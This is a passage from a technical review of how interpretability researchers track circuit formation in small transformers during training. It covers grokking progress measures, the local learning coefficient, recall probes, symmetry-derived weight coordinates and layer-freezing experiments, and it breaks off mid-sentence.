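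To compute restricted loss, the experimenter fits waves to the model's scores on all 12,769 pairs, including the unseen ones, and discards whatever the waves don't fit. This averages away irregularities that the model itself can't remove. A low restricted loss therefore shows that the model's output contains a usable solution, even if the model can't yet answer unseen pairs. Excluded loss shows whether the model's answers on the training pairs depend on that solution. A rise in excluded loss is therefore stronger evidence than a fall in restricted loss that the model has changed how it does the task.

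Both measures depend on hindsight, because the key frequencies are identified at the end of the run. Five frequencies selected this way will tend to look promising earlier in training. A useful control would be to compute the same curves for frequencies that did not become key.

### Different groups and different seeds

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on several groups and found a general form of the algorithm. The network assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g) so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), which means that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. It then scores each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in a plane, and the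 score becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)).

Their main example was the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects, learned by a network with a single hidden layer and no attention. Six families of matrices, called representations, could each contribute to a solution. At every checkpoint, they computed the correlation between the network's scores and the scores each representation would produce. The simplest representation, which records only whether a reordering is odd or even, appeared around epoch 250. A second, much more informative one appeared around epoch 50,000. Their final correlations were 0.51 and 0.77, which together account for about 85% of the variance. The other four contributed nothing at the end.

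Models learned the same algorithm across groups and architectures, but which representations they used, how many, and the order in which these formed varied with the random seed. A theory could therefore correctly predict the kind of solution without predicting which version a given run will produce. A measure built from one run's key frequencies might even stay flat in another run where the model learns the same algorithm with different frequencies.

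### Are the measures tracking the cause?

*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that existing measures describe properties of models with small weights without proving that those properties are necessary. In its analysis of modular arithmetic, weight decay makes the number embeddings more uniform, but this isn't enough for generalisation, which also depends on where the training examples lie.

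To test the second part, they arranged all pairs modulo 97 in a square grid, withheld a block of it, and trained on 30% of the rest. With training pairs drawn at random from the whole grid, test accuracy reached 100%. With a withheld square 46 cells wide, it peaked at 79%, and with one 61 cells wide, at 57%. Withholding a large enough strip prevented grokking altogether. This supports their claim that small weights don't guarantee generalisation. However, withholding a square also reduces the number of training examples, from about 2,800 for the full grid to about 1,700 with the larger square. Grokking is known to depend on the amount of data, so this could explain some of the loss in accuracy.

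Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

MED(t) = (1/p) × Σ ‖φₜ(i + 1) − φₜ(i)‖, summed over i = 0, …, p − 1,

where p is the modulus, φₜ(i) is the embedding of i at epoch t, and φₜ(p) stands for φₜ(0). For four primes between 47 and 379, its curve closely resembled that of the test loss.

MED can be computed without a Fourier transform or key frequencies, but it depends on the scale of the embeddings as well as their arrangement. If weight decay halved every embedding, MED would halve too, although the numbers would be arranged in the same way. The trigonometric algorithm also doesn't require neighbouring numbers to be close. At frequency 52, consecutive numbers in Nanda and colleagues' model lie about 166 degrees apart on the circle. MED can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the circuit. In Gu and colleagues'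 experiments on transformers with more layers, MED kept falling while test accuracy swung widely.

### Do they give advance warning?

In Nanda and colleagues' run, the restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the test loss. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether the restricted loss also falls earlier on another task. They trained a network with four hidden layers and no attention to decide whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity (both odd or both even). On a 48 × 48 grid of inputs, the correct answers form a checkerboard, so the restricted loss is calculated from only the part of the model's output that matches that pattern.

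In four runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Two measures modelled on those of Barak and colleagues did no better. The overall movement of the weights levelled off early in training, and the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer grew only around the time the model generalised.

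This is a clear counterexample to the idea that progress measures generally provide a long lead, but it is weaker evidence of how often they fail. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks and took the four runs from the 105 that met their requirements for a long plateau, a fast rise and high final accuracy. Selecting for sharp transitions could select for runs in which the mechanism forms late and quickly. Their measures also detect only one pattern in the output and the last hidden layer, so they could miss preparatory changes elsewhere in the network.

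Lin and Wang found an earlier sign of change by intervening in training. They raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded when the model generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to how long the model took to generalise. Later, raising weight decay reliably made the model generalise sooner, and lowering it made the model generalise later. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed model reached 90% test accuracy. The method can't give advance warning in practice, because the experimenter has to wait for each altered copy to generalise before knowing its response, and scanning one run took 3,310 copies. But the result is evidence that the network's state had changed while standard measures were flat.

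In language models, some internal changes appear before performance improves. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which attention patterns that follow syntax formed before a model improved on a grammar benchmark, and another in which attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge. They also note that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identify the structure in the finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own measures, which give no threshold for predicting when the transition will come.

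Even if a progress measure changes before the loss does, that doesn't show that the change causes the loss to fall. Clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values during training, can test whether the part of the model being measured limits the speed of learning.

### The local learning coefficient

Restricted loss requires knowing the algorithm the model uses, and so do recall probes, which check whether a weight matrix retrieves the right pairs. Nobody knows the algorithm behind most behaviours of large models. Some measures don't require it because they describe the weights or the loss without reference to any mechanism. The sum of squared weights is the simplest of these, and the local learning coefficient is the most developed.

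The coefficient estimates how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a given solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

apart from a more slowly varying factor, and λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the allowed range has width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom of the valley is flatter and λ = 1/4. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter and λ = 1, but if w₂ has no effect on the loss, λ goes back to 1/2. A lower coefficient thus means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost untouched. In a large network researchers can't compute the volume directly, so they estimate λ by sampling weights around the checkpoint with noisy gradient steps.

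According to Barez and colleagues, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated coefficient in transformers changes when identifiable developmental events occur during training. This makes it useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine. It could also help detect changes that nobody has yet defined a score for.

But λ is a single number for the whole network, and very different changes can produce the same value. In the example above, losses of w₁² + w₂² and w₃² + w₄² both give λ = 1, although they depend on different weights. Changes can also cancel, since building a new circuit could raise λ by as much as discarding memorised answers lowers it. A jump in λ is therefore a reason to look for a mechanism, but one could also form while λ stays flat. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is often untrue in the middle of training.

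So far, researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to known events once training was over. Barez and colleagues point out that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened.

### Abandoned solutions

A measure built from the final mechanism can't detect a mechanism that the model used for a while and then dropped. Suppose a model doing modular addition relied on frequency 20 for several thousand epochs before switching to the five key frequencies. During that time, restricted loss would stay high because it discards frequency 20, and excluded loss would stay low because it keeps that frequency, so the curves would look just like memorisation.

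This is plausible. In Nanda and colleagues' finished model, the embedding contained a sixth strong frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. It may be left over from an earlier solution, or it may never have mattered, and the two losses can't distinguish these cases. Chughtai and colleagues' approach is better here because they tracked all six representations, not just the two that survived, but they would still have missed any temporary solution that used a different algorithm.

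If a theory names the candidate mechanisms in advance, the experimenter can define a measure for each before training starts. In the three-layer transformer with three possible induction circuits, for example, the experimenter would track all three in every run, including the two that the model doesn't end up using. Choosing the measures then doesn't require hindsight, and the experimenter can learn from a rival circuit that strengthens and then fades.

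### Smooth and sharp metrics

The gap between a flat loss and a rising progress measure could also come from the choice of metric. Barez and colleagues discuss the objection by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that sudden abilities in larger language models are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the accuracy on each digit improves steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises at an accelerating rate, from 3% to 17% to 59%.

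Later work has found sharp changes in continuous metrics too, including the losses on individual examples and internal representations within a single training run. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all. Metric choice doesn't fully explain grokking, because Nanda and colleagues saw the test loss drop suddenly as well as the accuracy jump.

The same objection applies to progress measures, and it can work in either direction. For example, in a two-way choice, the correct answer's score might exceed the wrong one's by 0.001, with this margin doubling every 500 epochs. After 3,000 epochs the margin would be 64 times as large, but the loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), would only have fallen from 0.693 to 0.662. After another 3,000 epochs the loss would be 0.017. A plot of the loss would show a plateau and then a sudden drop, while a plot of the logarithm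 of the margin would be a straight line. Lin and Wang's restricted loss is a loss of this kind, so it could stay flat while the checkerboard component slowly grows.

Both curves are correct, because whether learning counts as "gradual" or "abrupt" depends on the quantity and the scale. The fairest way to test a theory's prediction about how a quantity grows is to plot that quantity on a scale where the prediction has a definite shape. If the theory predicts exponential growth, for instance, the plot should be a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and a bend in that line would count against the theory even if the loss curve looked as expected.

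## Measuring whether the weights take the predicted form

Some theories predict what individual weight matrices will contain once a circuit has formed. A researcher can test such a prediction by writing down the predicted matrix, called the target, and measuring how well the trained matrix matches it. Comparing the two entry by entry is usually misleading, because a trained matrix can do exactly what the theory predicts even when most of its entries differ from the target's. Better tests measure what the trained matrix does to the vectors that matter for the circuit, or how much of the matrix lies along directions the theory specifies.

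### Weight matrices as associative memories

Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors and returns the second vector of a pair when it receives the first. The pair (u, v) is stored as the outer product vuᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of u. If u has length 1, multiplying this matrix by u gives v. A single matrix can hold many pairs as a weighted sum:

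W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼuᵢᵀ.

The pairs don't interfere if the u vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the v vectors are too. The score vⱼᵀWuᵢ then equals αᵢⱼ, the strength of the stored link from uᵢ to vⱼ. Random vectors of length 1 come close to this when they have many dimensions. In 128 dimensions, the size Bietti and colleagues mostly used, two such vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.09 instead of 0.

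Gradient descent builds memories of this kind. When a matrix sits between fixed input and output embeddings, each training step adds outer products vₖuᵢᵀ to it, scaled by how far the model underestimates the probability of output k after input i. This strengthens the link between i and k, or weakens it if the model overestimates that probability.

This also shows why individual entries are a poor guide. Suppose a 128 × 128 matrix starts with random entries of variance 1/128, a common choice, and training adds 65 pairs with strength 1. The squares of the random entries add up to about 128, while the stored pairs contribute only about 65, so about two-thirds of the total is still noise. But the noise shifts the score of any one pair by only about 0.09, so the memory works almost perfectly.

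### The bigram task and its targets

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. In Bietti and colleagues' task, the tokens are 65 different characters, most of which follow each other as often as they do in a collection of Shakespeare's writing. The exceptions are the trigger characters, whose successors change from one sequence to the next. The model can store the ordinary bigrams in its weights, but it has to find the triggers' successors in the context.

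Bietti and colleagues simplified the transformer so that they would know in advance which vectors each matrix should link. They fixed the embeddings, the first layer's value and output matrices, and the second layer's value matrix at random values, and they merged the query and key matrices in each layer into one. This left three attention matrices to learn, plus a linear feed-forward matrix after the second attention layer.

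Let pₜ be the embedding of position t, e(k) the input embedding of character k, and o(k) its output embedding. Let m(k) be the mark that the first layer writes when it copies k, and r(k) the vector that the second layer's value matrix produces from k. The targets for the induction circuit are

K₁ = Σ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ, summed over positions t = 2, …, T,

K₂ = Σ e(k) m(k)ᵀ, summed over the possible triggers,

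O₂ = Σ o(k) r(k)ᵀ, summed over all characters.

K₁ makes each position attend to the one before it, K₂ makes a trigger attend to its own mark, and O₂ turns the character found there into a prediction.

The sum in K₂ depends on the training data. When Bietti and colleagues kept the same triggers throughout training, the second-layer head of an ordinary two-layer transformer attended mainly to characters that followed those triggers. When they drew new triggers for every sequence, the head responded to every repeated character. If a researcher trained a model with five fixed triggers but summed over all 65 characters in the target, they might therefore find that the model had learned only 5 of the 65 pairs, even though it had learned everything the task required.

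### The recall probe

The recall probe is the share of target pairs that a matrix retrieves correctly. If M is the set of target pairs (i, j), then

R(W) = (1/|M|) × the number of pairs (i, j) in M for which vⱼᵀWuᵢ is larger than vₗᵀWuᵢ for every other output l.

Take a second-layer attention matrix that should match the characters a, b and c to their own marks. Suppose its scores are as follows.

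| Current character | Mark of a | Mark of b | Mark of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For each mark, the probe finds the character with the highest score. The marks of a and b retrieve the right characters, but the mark of c retrieves a, because a scores 3 and c scores 2. Recall is therefore 2/3.

If every entry of the matrix were a hundred times smaller, the order of the scores would be the same and recall would still be 2/3, but the head would behave very differently. In a context containing each mark once, b originally gives its own mark 99.5% of its attention. After the change, its scores would be 0, 0.06 and 0, and its own mark would get 34.7%, hardly more than an even share. Recall can therefore be high long before a head attends sharply, so researchers should also track the size of the scores or the attention shares.

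Another weakness of the formula, for attention matrices, is that it compares characters for a given mark (down a column), while softmax compares marks for a given character (along a row). In the table, the probe counts c as a failure, yet c would give 79% of its attention to the right mark. Conversely, if b scored 5 with a's mark and 4 with its own, recall would still be 2/3, but b would attend mostly to the wrong mark. The output matrix doesn't have this problem, because there softmax, like the formula, compares the possible outputs for a given input.

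Low recall doesn't necessarily mean the circuit is incomplete, either. Bietti and colleagues found that the first layer learned to attend to the previous position much faster in the first 64 positions than later in their 256-character sequences. They suggest that the circuit usually needs only the first occurrence of each trigger, which tends to come early. A head that had learned only those early positions would retrieve 63 of 255 pairs, a recall of about 0.25, but those might include most of the pairs the circuit uses.

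Probing each matrix separately can also help show which one is learning slowly, which the loss curve alone can't do. In-context learning was slower when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers changed between sequences. From the probes, Bietti and colleagues suspect that using fewer or rarer triggers mainly slowed learning in the output matrix, and that changing the triggers between sequences slowed it in the attention matrices.

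### When the target stops fitting

Bietti and colleagues also wrote down a target for the feed-forward matrix, which they expected to store the ordinary bigrams. Recall would be a poor measure here because a token can have many possible successors in those bigrams, so they calculated the predictions that the matrix makes on its own and measured how far these were from the true frequencies.

When all the matrices trained together, the model learned the ordinary bigrams first. Recall for the output matrix also rose quickly, but in-context predictions improved only a little until the attention matrices caught up. Later in training, the output and feed-forward matrices moved slightly away from the targets they had earlier matched well.

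Bietti and colleagues tentatively suggest that the two matrices had begun to compete. The feed-forward matrix reads the residual stream after the second attention layer has written to it, so once the induction head works, this matrix receives the retrieved character as well as the current one. It can use both to select between predictions, which is particularly useful when any character might be a trigger. The target for this matrix assumed that it stored only ordinary bigrams.

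The output matrix can then lose recall without making the model worse. Suppose it gives the right character a score of 2 and a wrong one a score of 3, while the feed-forward matrix lowers the wrong character's score by 2. The probe records a failure, but the model's combined scores are 2 and 1, so it still predicts the right character.

Choosing the target before training prevents researchers from fitting it to the results, but the target may still be incomplete. If recall falls while in-context accuracy holds, the computation has probably spread across more matrices, and the next step is to test their combined effect. If both fall, the circuit may be deteriorating.

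### Why 19 numbers are enough

Muşat and colleagues (2025) derived the possible form of the weights from the symmetry of the data. In their simplified transformer, each token has a content vector, which represents an item or label, and a separate position vector, both of length D. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. The weights therefore divide into D × D blocks that each link one kind of vector to another. There are 4 blocks in the first layer, 16 in the second and 8 in the output matrix.

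The proof relies on the fact that rotating or reflecting all the content vectors together leaves the average gradient unchanged. If G is that gradient for a block that links content to content, and E is the rotation or reflection, then

EGEᵀ = G for every such E.

With D = 2, let the rows of G be (a, b) and (c, d). Reversing the sign of the first coordinate changes the rows to (a, −b) and (−c, d), so b and c must be zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges a and d, so a and d must be equal. G is therefore a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number determines the whole block.

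A block that links content to position must be zero, because flipping the sign of every content vector would flip the block's sign. A block that links positions to positions can be a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of the fixed matrix M that links an item's position to its label's, so it has two free numbers. A content block has one. The first layer has one content block and one position block, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 numbers. The second has four of each, which gives 4 + 8 = 12. The output matrix has four content blocks, which adds 4 numbers for a total of 19. Weights that start at zero have this form, and every gradient step preserves it.

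Researchers can also use the 19 directions to measure weights that don't have exactly this form. The coordinate of a matrix W along a direction B is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the sum of the squared entries of B. For example, if W has rows (3, 1) and (0, 5), its coordinate along the identity is (3 + 5)/2 = 4. The squared entries of W sum to 35, and those of the matrix with 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere sum to 32, so that matrix accounts for 91% of the squared size of W.

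This share measures how well the theory describes the weights. As a baseline, with D = 32 the model has 28,672 weights, so random weights would have only about 0.07% of their squared size along the 19 directions. Unlike recall, the coordinates depend on scale, so a matrix a hundred times smaller has coordinates a hundred times smaller.

### Training only three coordinates

Muşat and colleagues tracked all 19 coordinates through training and found that the loss dropped as the three that form the induction circuit (α, β and γ) grew. When they restricted training to those three, the circuit formed slightly sooner, which showed that it doesn't need the other 16.

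The restriction imposed the predicted structure, so the final weights of the restricted run are not further evidence for it. The run is informative because the three coordinates grew without intervention.

The 19-coordinate theorem assumes that the weights start at zero, the gradients are averaged, the query and key matrices are merged, and the model has no value matrices. The analysis of learning order and time also assumes that all the input vectors are orthogonal and that the query always refers to the last pair in the context. Muşat and colleagues checked that analysis, including its quadratic law for formation time, only in the three-coordinate model.

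The researchers checked only the final weights of the attention-only transformer with separate query and key matrices. This model also had value matrices, and it was trained on eight-pair sequences for 300 steps with an ordinary optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. To read its weights, they calculated the attention score between every pair of token or position embeddings, including the transformed copies written by earlier layers. The links that make up the induction circuit dominated in both attention layers and in the output matrix.

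The result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The model's residual stream had 2,048 dimensions for only 32 tokens and 32 positions, which left enough room to keep every transformed copy separate. A language model typically has far more tokens than dimensions, so its stored pairs interfere more.

### From one task to a family of tasks

In July 2026, Musat and colleagues extended the symmetry argument to tasks in which the next token depends on a list of short blocks of tokens. The simplest is finding an item's label in a list of item-label pairs. Others include k-hop induction, matching a longer run of preceding tokens, and the names task about John and Mary.

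Some tokens in this set-up have a usual partner. For example, "Alan" might usually precede "Turing". Swapping one pair of partners with another leaves the statistics of the data unchanged. A matrix that is also unchanged by these swaps has one value for linking a token to itself, one for linking it to its partner and one for everything else. The last value drops out if the embeddings average to zero, which leaves two token operations, matching the same token and matching its partner. Because blocks can appear anywhere, the position operations are matching the same position and matching the position a fixed number of steps back within the block.

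An attention head can apply any of these operations to the original embeddings or to any output of earlier heads. In a two-layer model with one head per layer and blocks of two tokens, this gives 4 possible operations in the first layer, 16 in the second and 8 in the output matrix. Each has its own coordinate, so 28 numbers describe the trainable weights.

Weights with this form make up an invariant manifold, meaning that training can't leave the set once it enters. The proof shows that the average gradient at any point in the set lies within the set, so a gradient step from that point stays in it.

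Invariance guarantees that weights starting on the manifold stay on it, but not that training brings other weights towards it. Let y be the distance from the manifold. If y changes at a rate of −y, it shrinks towards zero, and if it changes at a rate of +y, it grows from any small positive starting value. Both cases satisfy the theorem because y stays at zero if it starts there. In Musat and colleagues' two-layer run, the weights did become aligned with the manifold during training, but this may not happen with other data or architectures.

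The extension to full transformers is also less secure than the main theorem. Musat and colleagues only sketch how to allow learned value maps in place of fixed ones. Their argument for feed-forward layers requires that rotating a position vector before the layer's non-linear function has the same effect as rotating it afterwards, which isn't true in general. For example, ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating (1, 0) by half a circle and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0), but applying ReLU first and then rotating gives (−1, 0).

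### Competition between circuits

With these coordinates, one can watch several circuits grow in the same model. In the two-layer run, four of the 28 coordinates became large. Three formed the induction circuit, and the fourth, δ, linked each token directly to its memorised partner.

Musat and colleagues then deleted everything except chosen coordinates and tested the finished model in two ways. One test used only rare tokens, so the model had to use the context. The other used only common tokens and left the right pair out of the context, so the model had to rely on memory.

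| Weights kept | Accuracy from context | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| α, β, γ and δ | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| α, β and γ | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| δ only | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Removing any one of α, β and γ from the induction circuit reduced its accuracy to 0.05 or less, so the circuit needs all three. δ contains the memorised pairs almost perfectly, but the full model answers only 22% of the memory questions correctly. This is probably because the induction circuit still retrieves something from the context, and its wrong answer outweighs the memorised one. A mechanism can therefore be present in the weights but have little influence on the model's output.

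During training, δ grew first and then weakened the induction circuit's learning signal, as the formula with rare tokens and unusual continuations predicts. The proof of that formula assumes that a token's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the context, which the experiment's data didn't guarantee. The resulting error is on the order of the number of context pairs times the share of common tokens, divided by the number of different common tokens. With 4 pairs, 10% common tokens and 16 different ones, as in this run, that is only 0.025. At 90% common tokens it would be 0.225, which is too large to ignore.

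Musat and colleagues trained several thousand copies of the three-layer transformer with three possible induction circuits. They set two coordinates to random starting values between 0 and 0.6 and everything else to zero. The two coordinates were β, which lets the second layer use marks from the first, and β″, which lets the third layer use marks from the second. To identify the winning circuit, they kept only one circuit at a time and checked which gave the lowest loss.

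A large β″ tended to favour the circuit in layers 2 and 3, as expected. But a large β seemed to help the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which doesn't use β, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both β and β″ to be large. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large β″ strengthens the circuit in layers 2 and 3 enough to hold back the one in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to win. The boundaries between winning circuits fit this account, because they were sharp around the circuit in layers 2 and 3 but not between the other two, which cooperate.

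This explanation came after the results, and the experiment didn't test it directly. A direct test would prevent the circuit in layers 2 and 3 from growing and check whether a large β″ still helped the one in layers 1 and 2. Musat and colleagues also let only seven coordinates change, so the scan can't show how the competition would turn out in a model that starts with random values everywhere.

### Finding a circuit automatically

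The same coordinates can help researchers find an unknown circuit. Musat and colleagues trained five-layer transformers on two-hop induction, which chains two lookups. Their algorithm keeps only the part of the trained weights that lies on the manifold. It then removes one coordinate at a time, usually the one whose removal raises the loss least, and stops when any further removal would push the loss above a chosen limit.

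The recovered circuits contained the expected chain of lookups and some helper coordinates, which slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that can only keep or remove whole attention heads would miss the helper coordinates, because one head can contain both a main coordinate and its helpers.

The first step of the algorithm can also discard a real mechanism that lies outside the manifold. Researchers can check for this by comparing the loss before and after the projection. If two coordinates are redundant, so that either one is enough, the algorithm removes one and then has to keep the other. The circuit it finds may therefore not be the only working one in the model.

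Scaling up is difficult too. To keep every transformed copy in its own subspace, Musat and colleagues started from a base width of 32 dimensions and doubled the residual stream's width for each layer, which gave 1,024 dimensions for five layers. Twelve layers with one head each would need 131,072 dimensions, and more heads per layer would need far more. Practical models can't keep all these copies separate, so the manifold can be at best an approximation for them.

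### How rotations can hide a correct mechanism

Two models can compute exactly the same function with different-looking weights. The simplest case involves a head's query and key matrices. If R is a rotation, then

(RQx) · (RKy) = (Qx) · (Ky),

so replacing Q with RQ and K with RK changes every entry but none of the attention scores. A test that compares Q with a predicted Q could therefore fail for a head that works exactly as predicted. The test has to use the product QᵀK instead.

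Rotating the whole residual stream also leaves a model's predictions unchanged, provided that all the matrices that read from or write to the stream rotate with it. This holds exactly in models without layer normalisation and in models whose normalisation treats all directions alike. Suppose one model stores a link from (1, 0) to (1, 0) in a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). In a second model with the same design but a stream rotated by 90 degrees, both vectors become (0, 1), and the matrix has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The two matrices have no non-zero entry in the same place, yet each returns the right output for its own model's input.

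A recall probe avoids the problem if it uses the embeddings of the model it is testing. Bietti and colleagues made this easy by fixing the embeddings. When embeddings and value matrices are also learned, the vectors in the target change during training, and the researcher has to recalculate them at every checkpoint. Otherwise, measured recall could fall because the embeddings moved, even though the circuit still works. For the same reason, clamping part of a circuit with weights copied from another run may fail.

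In a large language model, finding the right vectors may be the hardest part. An attention head might match on grammatical number or the subject of a sentence instead of a specific token. If no one has identified the directions that represent those features, there are no pairs to test. Low recall for token embeddings then means only that the head doesn't store that particular set of links.

### Different paths to the same weights

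Even a perfect match to the target provides little information about how the model learned it. With fixed embeddings, training a single memory matrix is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. With suitable step sizes and enough training, different starting points and orders of examples lead to essentially the same predictions, so the finished matrix contains almost no information about which links formed first.

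The same applies to a whole circuit. Two transformers could both finish with full recall for K₁, K₂ and O₂, even if one learned to attend to the previous token first and the other learned this last. Only the transformer that learned it first would contradict the last-to-first theory. Repeating the measurements at closely spaced checkpoints can distinguish the two by showing the order in which the parts grew, whether the measurements use probes or coordinates.

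These measurements still don't show whether one part could have grown without another. When Bietti and colleagues trained the matrices together, the output matrix improved before the attention matrices did. This could mean that the attention matrices couldn't improve until the output matrix had, or just that they learn more slowly. To distinguish these explanations, Bietti and colleagues froze some of the matrices early in training and checked whether the others could still learn.

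## Freezing parts of the network during training

An experimenter freezes a set of weights by excluding it from updates for part or all of training. The network still uses the frozen weights in every calculation, and the remaining weights adapt to them. The experimenter chooses when to freeze the weights, and whether to unfreeze them later, based on the claim being tested.

| Design | Claim it tests |
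|---|---|
| Freeze a part at its random starting values and release it later | The other parts can learn before this one does |
| Freeze a part after it has trained for a while | Later learning needs further changes in this part |
| Never train the part | The network can solve the task without changing it |
| Train the parts in a prescribed order | This order is enough to build the mechanism |

In their run with only three trainable coordinates, Muşat and colleagues froze directions in the weights, rather than whole matrices, throughout training.

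The length of a delay also helps indicate how much the rest of the network learned during the freeze. Suppose a circuit normally forms at step 400, and the experimenter freezes one part for the first 300 steps. If the circuit forms at step 700, the rest of the network apparently made no useful progress during the freeze. If it still forms at step 400, the frozen part did not need those 300 steps of training. A result in between suggests that the other parts did some of their learning while that part was frozen.

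### Holding layers back until iteration 300

Bietti and colleagues used the first design to test the learning order in their bigram task. They removed the feed-forward matrix and scored the model only on characters that follow a trigger's second or later occurrence, which excluded the ordinary bigrams. The three remaining trainable matrices were K₁ and K₂, which control attention in the first and second layers, and the output matrix O₂. They froze different matrices at their random values until iteration 300 in different runs, and recorded accuracy and each matrix's recall probe score.

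With both attention matrices frozen, O₂ still learned the right pairs. As in Muşat and colleagues' analysis, an even average of the context was enough. The correct character is certain to be in the context, because it followed the trigger the first time, while the other characters are no more common than usual. Over many sequences, O₂ can therefore learn to raise the prediction for any character that appears in the context. Its recall was high, but the model's accuracy stayed poor because O₂ can't distinguish the answer from the other characters in the context.

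With O₂ frozen, the attention matrices learned nothing. To see why, let uₖ(t) be the amount by which the content at position t raises the score of character k after passing through O₂. While the second layer attends evenly to T positions, a small increase in the attention score of position t changes the score of k at the rate

(uₖ(t) − average of uₖ over all positions) / T.

If O₂ is random, this difference doesn't depend on whether position t holds the right character, so the gradients from different sequences largely cancel. Once O₂ has learned its pairs, the position that holds the right character raises that character's score more than other positions do, so the gradient pushes attention toward that position.

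The result for the two attention matrices was less clear. K₂ was easier to train with K₁ frozen than K₁ was with K₂ frozen, which fits the last-to-first order. But training them together seemed to work even better, possibly because each improvement in one strengthens the signal for the other. The experiment therefore supports a strict requirement for O₂ in this model, but only a preference for K₂ over K₁.

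### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues' theorem follows the same order, with one gradient step for each matrix. It covers a simpler case in which a single trigger occurs exactly twice, the second time at the end of the sequence. It also assumes that all characters are equally common, the three matrices start at zero, and each gradient is an average over infinite data.

The step on O₂ links each character's value to the matching output with strength η/(NT), where η is the step size, N is the number of characters and T is the sequence length. Wrong links are weaker by a factor of about N. O₂ also gains some unwanted links from the first layer's output, and the model's predictions remain close to random.

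The step on K₂ makes the trigger match its own mark, but the first layer still averages over everything before each position, so every position from the trigger onwards contains a little of that mark. The second layer attends to all of them, and the model tends to predict the trigger itself, which is usually wrong. Only the step on K₁ confines the mark to the position just after the trigger. Accuracy alone would therefore show almost no progress until the last step, although two of the three matrices already held the right links.

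The theorem shows that learning O₂, K₂ and K₁ in that order is sufficient. The freezing experiment suggests that the attention matrices can't start learning before O₂, which the theorem doesn't prove. In both cases, the reason is that O₂ first learns from evenly spread attention and then gives the attention matrices something to improve.

The experiment tested conditions that the theorem doesn't cover, so it doesn't confirm the theorem itself. For the step on K₂, the proof has a signal of order 1/T and an error of order at most T/N, so it guarantees success only when N is much larger than T². Bietti and colleagues describe part of this bound as crude. Their experiment used N = 65 characters and sequences of length T = 256, which suggests that the mechanism works far outside the range where they can prove it. They also tested the assumption of infinite data for O₂ and found that a one-step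 estimate extracted useful signal from tens of thousands of tokens.

Only runs in which all the matrices train together show the order that the network follows without intervention. In those runs, recall for O₂ did improve first. The probes behaved similarly in a fuller model with trained embeddings, a non-linear feed-forward layer and layer normalisation. That model had no frozen layers, though, so the claim that attention can't start before O₂ still rests on the simplified model.

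### Plasticity windows

In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) froze layers after they had started learning to find out how long each layer has to keep changing for later abilities to appear on time. They call this period the layer's plasticity window.

Their model was a four-layer transformer with about 2 million weights, and their tasks came from Alchemy, a benchmark built on puzzles about stones and potions. In each puzzle, eight stones sit at the corners of a cube, and potions move a stone along the edges. The potions come in three pairs with opposite effects. The stones and the effects of the potions differ between puzzles, so the model has to work them out from examples in the prompt. Saha and colleagues used three kinds of task:

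- In the missing-potion task, the prompt leaves out every example of one pair, and the model has to infer its effects from the others.
- In composition, the prompt shows the effect of every single potion, and the model predicts the result of applying two to five in a row.
- In decomposition, the prompt shows only sequences of two to five potions, and the model predicts the effect of one.

The model learned each task in stages. In composition it first restricted its answers to the eight stones in the prompt, out of 108 possible ones. It then restricted them to the stones reachable in the given number of steps, and finally picked the right one. The overall accuracy is a product,

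P(correct) = P(in prompt) × P(reachable | in prompt) × P(correct | reachable).

With two potions, three stones are reachable, so a model that has completed only the first two stages should be right about a third of the time. Queries with more potions did not take noticeably longer to learn, but in decomposition, longer sequences in the prompt delayed learning.

At ten-epoch intervals, Saha and colleagues took a copy of the partly trained model, froze one transformer layer or the token embeddings for good, and trained everything else as before. With three seeds per setting, this came to about 4,700 runs. They measured

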